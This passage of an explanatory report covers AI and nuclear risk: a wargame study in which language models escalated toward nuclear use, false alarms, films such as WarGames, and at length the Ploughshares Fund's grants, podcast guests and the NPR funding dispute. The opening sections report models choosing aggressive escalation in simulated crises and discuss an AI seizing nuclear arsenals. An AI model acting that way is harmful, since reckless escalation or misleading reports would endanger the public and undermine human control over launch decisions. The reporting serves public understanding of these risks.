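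Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". Some of the aggression may come from the set-up. Some scenarios included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning as a reason to press on. A game that always has a winner also gives a losing player little reason to make concessions. No people played the same games, so the study cannot show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. In an earlier experiment that Payne cites, on a crisis between the United States and China, language models were more aggressive than national security experts. The totals for at least the top of the ladder include accidents as well as choices.

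A deadline in the game was the last turn, after which the losing side had lost for good. It did not give the model less time to think. GPT-5.2 was reacting to certain defeat, a different pressure from that on a president with seven minutes to judge a warning. Payne also could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other features of the scenarios.

The study shows that a model can look cautious in one test and reckless in another. This matters more for military staff who might try out a model in calm conditions and then ask it for options in a crisis. It matters less for the launch decision, which no government is offering to a language model.

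### Seizing the missiles or fooling their owners

There is much less evidence that a machine could do what the Entity does. To seize the world's arsenals, it would have to break into several countries' separate systems, and no publicly known intrusion has given anyone control of a nuclear weapon. Vessey's answer to Reagan is a reason not to be complacent, because the officers who left lines open had undone the protection everyone else assumed was there. Better hacking tools, including AI, would raise the risk, but the defences are the ones a country already needs against hostile governments.

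Warning systems that did not use AI have given false alarms of nuclear attack several times, including at NORAD in the United States. Less than four months after *WarGames* opened, a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Chatham House uses the case to show what a false positive from an AI might do.

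Chatham House also sees a possible benefit, because quicker analysis could give leaders more time to decide. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast described the same hope that AI could pick out real threats and list a president's options faster than people can. But the speaker objected that people had prevented disaster in the Cold War by stepping back when automated systems failed. A system that gave the president three more minutes would be worth having only if officers could still use some of that time to check it.

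Singer expects AI to make war more likely mainly because of what people believe about it. Before the First World War, Germany built far fewer battleships than Britain and still felt able to compete, and China now deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Leaders who think the winner in AI takes everything would not accept being so far behind. They also cannot count a rival's AI the way they can count its ships, so they may exaggerate the threat, as Americans did with the imaginary "missile gap" of the Cold War. Fake images add to the confusion, and Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to some.

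His argument about speed is weaker. In the AI Frontiers article, he says that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to steer, get much closer before anyone detects them and so cut decision time to single-digit minutes. But a rocket carries the glider up, and infrared satellites can detect that rocket like any other. The defender loses radar tracking and a clear idea of the target, which is serious, but may still get the first warning. AI is also not the main cause of the problem, since a glider that manoeuvred without it would be just as hard to track.

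### What films can teach

Singer thinks that cinema has helped focus attention on AI that launches missiles and away from more likely dangers. The publicity for the King's study supports this view. The *New York Post* wrote of "bloodthirsty AI models", and Payne took the title of his essay on the results, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), from a line in *WarGames*.

Films reach people who will never read a policy paper. *WarGames* grossed $125 million worldwide, according to EncycloReader's *WarGames*. Later in 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After* and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". Some people have linked that film to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that he signed four years later, though a diary entry is weak evidence for such a large effect. Oppenheim admitted to Bateman that hoping to change policy with a film "smacks of hubris", but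 he thinks past cuts in nuclear arsenals depended on public pressure. Outrider (2026), a foundation that also works on nuclear issues, invited screenwriters and producers to a summit with experts that October on subjects including AI.

*WarGames* did some good despite its improbable plot, because Reagan asked General Vessey about the plausible part, whether someone could break into the Pentagon's computers, and Vessey could find out. Most viewers can't ask a general whether a film is plausible, which is a good reason for an arms control podcast to discuss films. *A House of Dynamite* would give the hosts more to say about AI than *The Final Reckoning* would, because its president has to act on incomplete information, and it is easy to imagine an AI confidently misidentifying who fired the missile.

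## A funder that publishes: its place in the arms control debate on AI

Ploughshares spends far more on other people's work than on its own podcast. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2023), it made about $4.8 million in grants in the year to June 2023. It spent another $2.4 million on its own programmes, most of which did not involve broadcasting. According to its *Applying For a Grant*, the grants can also pay for direct lobbying.

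Its campaign against sole authority shows how the money turns into influence. Ploughshares' *2018 Annual Report* (2018) lists $25,000 for research on the president's power to launch and for explaining it to policymakers. It also lists $90,000 for ReThink Media to help nuclear policy groups make their case to journalists on sole authority and North Korea. Ploughshares' *2019 Annual Report* (2019) adds $80,000 for a coordinator to work towards ending sole authority. *The Button* and the podcast interviews about it followed in 2020. Ploughshares' *2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists $12,500 to promote a short video on the subject by Global Zero, a disarmament group.

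A congressional aide who looked into sole authority in those years could have come across a researcher, a campaigner, a book, a podcast and a video that all made much the same case and were all connected to Ploughshares. The foundation need not have told anyone what to think, since foundations mostly fund people who already agree with them, and Perry had worried about false alarms for forty years. The money gives such people time to work and helps them find an audience. But agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. The foundation's influence also has limits, since the president still has sole authority.

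### Which guests had grants

Several guests on the episodes about false alarms and new weapons had received money from Ploughshares or worked for organisations that had. Ploughshares' *2020 Annual Report* (2020) lists the grants to Matt Korda and Cynthia Lazaroff. Each fiscal year runs from July to June and is named after the year in which it ends.

| Guest | On the podcast | Grant |
|---|---|---|
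| William Perry | 2020 and 2021 | $35,000 in fiscal 2018, with a further grant in 2019, for his public advocacy |
| Cynthia Lazaroff | March 2021 | $15,000 in fiscal 2020 for a mentoring programme for women |
| Matt Korda | August 2021 | $80,000 in fiscal 2020 for a report against replacing the silo missiles |
| Shannon Bugos | October 2021 | $170,000 in fiscal 2021 to her employer, the Arms Control Association |
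| Terrell Jermaine Starr | November 2021 | $15,000 in fiscal 2021 for episodes of his own podcast, *Black Diplomats* |

Korda's case is the clearest. Ploughshares paid for his report criticising the reasons for building new American silo missiles and later had him on the podcast, but to talk about China's silos. The grant to Lazaroff was unrelated to the false missile alert she described.

The connection between grants and guests is weakest for those who spoke about computers, and there is little sign that Ploughshares paid for the opinions on hacking and AI that it broadcast. Herbert Lin works at a Stanford centre that received $150,000 from Ploughshares in fiscal 2018, but that money was for diplomacy over Korea. Ryan Dukeman, who talked about AI, is not in the grant lists for 2020 or 2021.

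### What Ploughshares has funded and written on AI

Ploughshares' *2025 Annual Report* lists nearly 60 grants, worth about $3.1 million. None of their descriptions mentions AI. Nor do the grant descriptions in its lists for 2018 to 2021 or on *Our Grantees*, its page of current grants. The closest matches are three small, older grants. In fiscal 2018, Ploughshares gave $14,900 for Ankit Panda's research on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons in relations between the United States and North Korea, and $25,000 for Beyza Unal's work on cyber weaknesses in NATO's nuclear systems. In 2020, it gave $25,000 for a meeting of former ministers with "new technology" on the agenda.

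These descriptions are usually one sentence long, so they could omit some work on AI. A group with a general grant can spend part of it on AI without the funder mentioning the subject.

The foundation appears to have written almost nothing about AI either. Four web searches turned up no article, report or statement on AI under its own name. They could have missed something in its Story Center, an online collection where forty pieces by grantees, staff and artists appeared in 2025. The annual report's examples of these pieces range from Iran and missile defence to papal statements on nuclear weapons.

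The 2025 report mentions AI once. Ploughshares had just helped launch Women Transforming Global Security, a network of women leaders, and the network's organisers thought members might work on "strengthening norms around AI and nuclear risk". The report doesn't specify which norms. A year later, Ploughshares' anniversary page didn't include AI among today's nuclear threats. It described them with a map of a bomb hitting Washington, a count of each country's warheads and a guide to compensation for radiation victims.

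### Its grantees work on AI with other funders' money

Two organisations that Ploughshares has supported for years, the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists, have much more to say about AI. Like Lin, the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, argues in its September 2026 editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough. Governments have not agreed what the phrase means or how to enforce it. He worries that commanders will choose from a computer's list of options and overlook any it left out. He also fears that weapons with AI targeting could hit sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response.

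Kimball proposes that the main nuclear powers formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants them to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might let an AI tool sort satellite images and draft warnings, but stop its output from putting bombers on alert until officers had checked the sensors themselves.

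A firebreak of this kind would help prevent a machine from acting when it shouldn't. It would do much less about Lin's worry that a president could be misled by the machine's reports, because it blocks the machine's actions but not its reports. Kimball's other proposals address that danger better. He wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which is close to the remedy in *The Button*, and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

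One country would also struggle to confirm that another had installed a firebreak, for the reason Lin gives about inspecting code. Still, a government that feared an accident would benefit from its own firebreak even if no rival installed one.

The Association is working out the details with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London. Their project uses "firebreaks" more loosely, for any specific policy that could prevent the worst results of putting AI into nuclear operations. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, specialists will first draw up a list of possible policies. The partners will then test them for the United States in tabletop exercises, and finally ask experts on other nuclear powers whether they would work there.

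The exercises may not settle much. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises crucial but not enough, and recommends extreme caution.

The principle that the project hopes to make practical already has high-level support. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It mattered that China and the United States could agree on this, but the statement was not a treaty, did not define human control and covered only the decision to use the weapons. Congress set out a similar policy that year, requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's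 decision. The Arms Control Association returned to the subject in November 2026 with two feature articles. One, *AI and Nuclear Command*, calls for agreements between countries to turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

The European Leadership Network names Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, as the funder of the Firebreaks project. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page is less specific, describing the project as a response to Carnegie's call for solutions. In October 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced seven grants of between $300,000 and $500,000 each for work on new technology and nuclear risk. Even the smallest would be larger than the largest grant on Ploughshares' 2025 list, which is $190,000. Together, the seven grants total between $2.1 million and $3.5 million, roughly as much as all of Ploughshares' grants that year.

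The gap is even wider at the Federation of American Scientists. Ploughshares gave it $90,000 in fiscal 2025 to analyse the world's arsenals and talk to the press. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had agreed to give it $1.5 million over 18 months, according to the Federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The grant also covered work on biological, cyber and autonomous weapons. Like Ploughshares, the institute takes sides, so readers of the Federation's work on AI have the same reason to ask who paid for it.

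One proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, points out that American nuclear command has more than 200 components and that some, including early-warning sensors, already use simple forms of AI. A fault in one component could spread to others, so testing each one alone would not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) followed in March with a report on a meeting of experts, who saw many opportunities for policies to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command and discussed ways AI might make nuclear war less likely. The 18-month grant was due to end that month, so it probably paid for the report. Ankit Panda, whose cybersecurity research Ploughshares had funded eight years earlier, wrote one of the two background papers.

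Longview Philanthropy, another funder, supports work on AI in nuclear command at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that announced four new working groups in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). In his AI Frontiers article, Singer names ten backers of research on AI and nuclear war, including the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic and the MacArthur Foundation. Ploughshares isn't one of them, although he doesn't present the list as complete.

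It is reasonable for a small foundation to leave AI to richer ones. If Ploughshares helped to end launch on warning, it would reduce the danger from a mistaken AI without funding a study of AI. Its general grants also help to sustain the organisations that do such studies. When Nobel laureates and nuclear experts discussed AI in nuclear weapons in July 2026, the panel included Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, and a speaker from OpenAI, and an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* chaired it. Ploughshares funds both the Association and the *Bulletin*. But leaving AI to others fits less well with its ambition to be a "focal point" for everyone who works on nuclear danger, since those people now spend a good deal of time on AI.

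### The dispute over National Public Radio

Ploughshares' grants to journalists caused a political row in 2016. That May *The New York Times Magazine* profiled Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, who described how the White House had sold the Iran nuclear agreement to the public. Rhodes mentioned "outside groups like Ploughshares" and said of the experts quoted in the press, "We created an echo chamber". The Associated Press then reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 in 2015 for coverage that included Iran's nuclear programme. The story, published by MPR News as *Did $100K grant to NPR help sell Iran nukes deal?* (2016), noted that outside groups were increasingly paying for journalism, but that Ploughshares was unusual because of its prominence in a partisan fight. One critical account, the Hudson Institute's *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo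 Chamber*, went further and treated the media grants as part of the campaign for the agreement.

NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, investigated and found that NPR had not taken money for favourable coverage and that its funders had not interfered with its journalists (NPR, 2016). Her office reviewed 254 broadcast stories about the agreement. In the 136 that included an opinion for or against it, 160 people spoke in favour and 102 against. The imbalance surprised her, but it doesn't show what effect the grant had, because she didn't compare NPR with a broadcaster that Ploughshares didn't fund. Obama and Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister and a leading opponent of the agreement, had two interviews each.

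Jensen found it more serious that NPR had put many Ploughshares-funded experts on air to praise the agreement without telling listeners about the funding. In a March 2015 story, NPR interviewed Joseph Cirincione, then the foundation's president, without mentioning that Ploughshares was paying for some of NPR's reporting. NPR's rules required producers to ask guests about such conflicts. Its managers accepted that the process had failed, and Jensen suggested that NPR stop taking grants for reporting on specific, highly controversial issues.

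Ploughshares replied that foundations often pay for coverage of neglected subjects, and that its support did not influence what NPR broadcast, "nor would we want it to". It repeated this in January 2020, after Mike Pompeo, by then secretary of state, claimed that its support for NPR in 2015 had been undisclosed. Ploughshares was right that the grant was public, because both organisations had listed it in their annual reports. It quoted Jensen's conclusion that NPR had not sold its coverage, but left out her findings about the guests. Rhodes later joined the foundation's board, and its *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists him as a director.

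The foundation accepts that funding can matter, because in fiscal 2020 it paid $15,000 for research into defence contractors' donations to American think tanks.

The fund's own podcast is more open than the NPR arrangement was, since everyone can see who makes it. But listeners may not realise that a guest introduced as an independent expert gets some of their money from the host's employer. The host could fix this by mentioning the grant, as NPR's rules require. Even then, guests who hope for another grant would have a reason not to argue with the fund on its programme.

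Funders now also pay for journalism about AI and nuclear weapons. Outrider runs a fund for reporters and other creators who cover the subject. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The New York Times Company* (2025), Carnegie is supporting two years of opinion pieces on nuclear dangers, including the link with AI. Jensen's advice would apply most strongly if either funder were also campaigning for a particular law or treaty on AI.

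### Who is listening?

Ploughshares claims "major gains in public engagement" in its 2025 report but gives no audience figures for the podcast.

Its other outreach is easier to trace. In fiscal 2018 it spent $14,995 to encourage discussion of the nuclear threat around the season finale of *Madam Secretary*, a television drama. Over the next two years, well before the podcast's film season, it gave the University of Southern California $100,000 to connect nuclear experts with the entertainment industry. In March 2025 it joined more than ten other organisations to deliver signed copies of Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* to every member of Congress. At the opening of the event, Representative John Garamendi told the campaigners that nuclear weapons were "not in the immediate minds of Americans".
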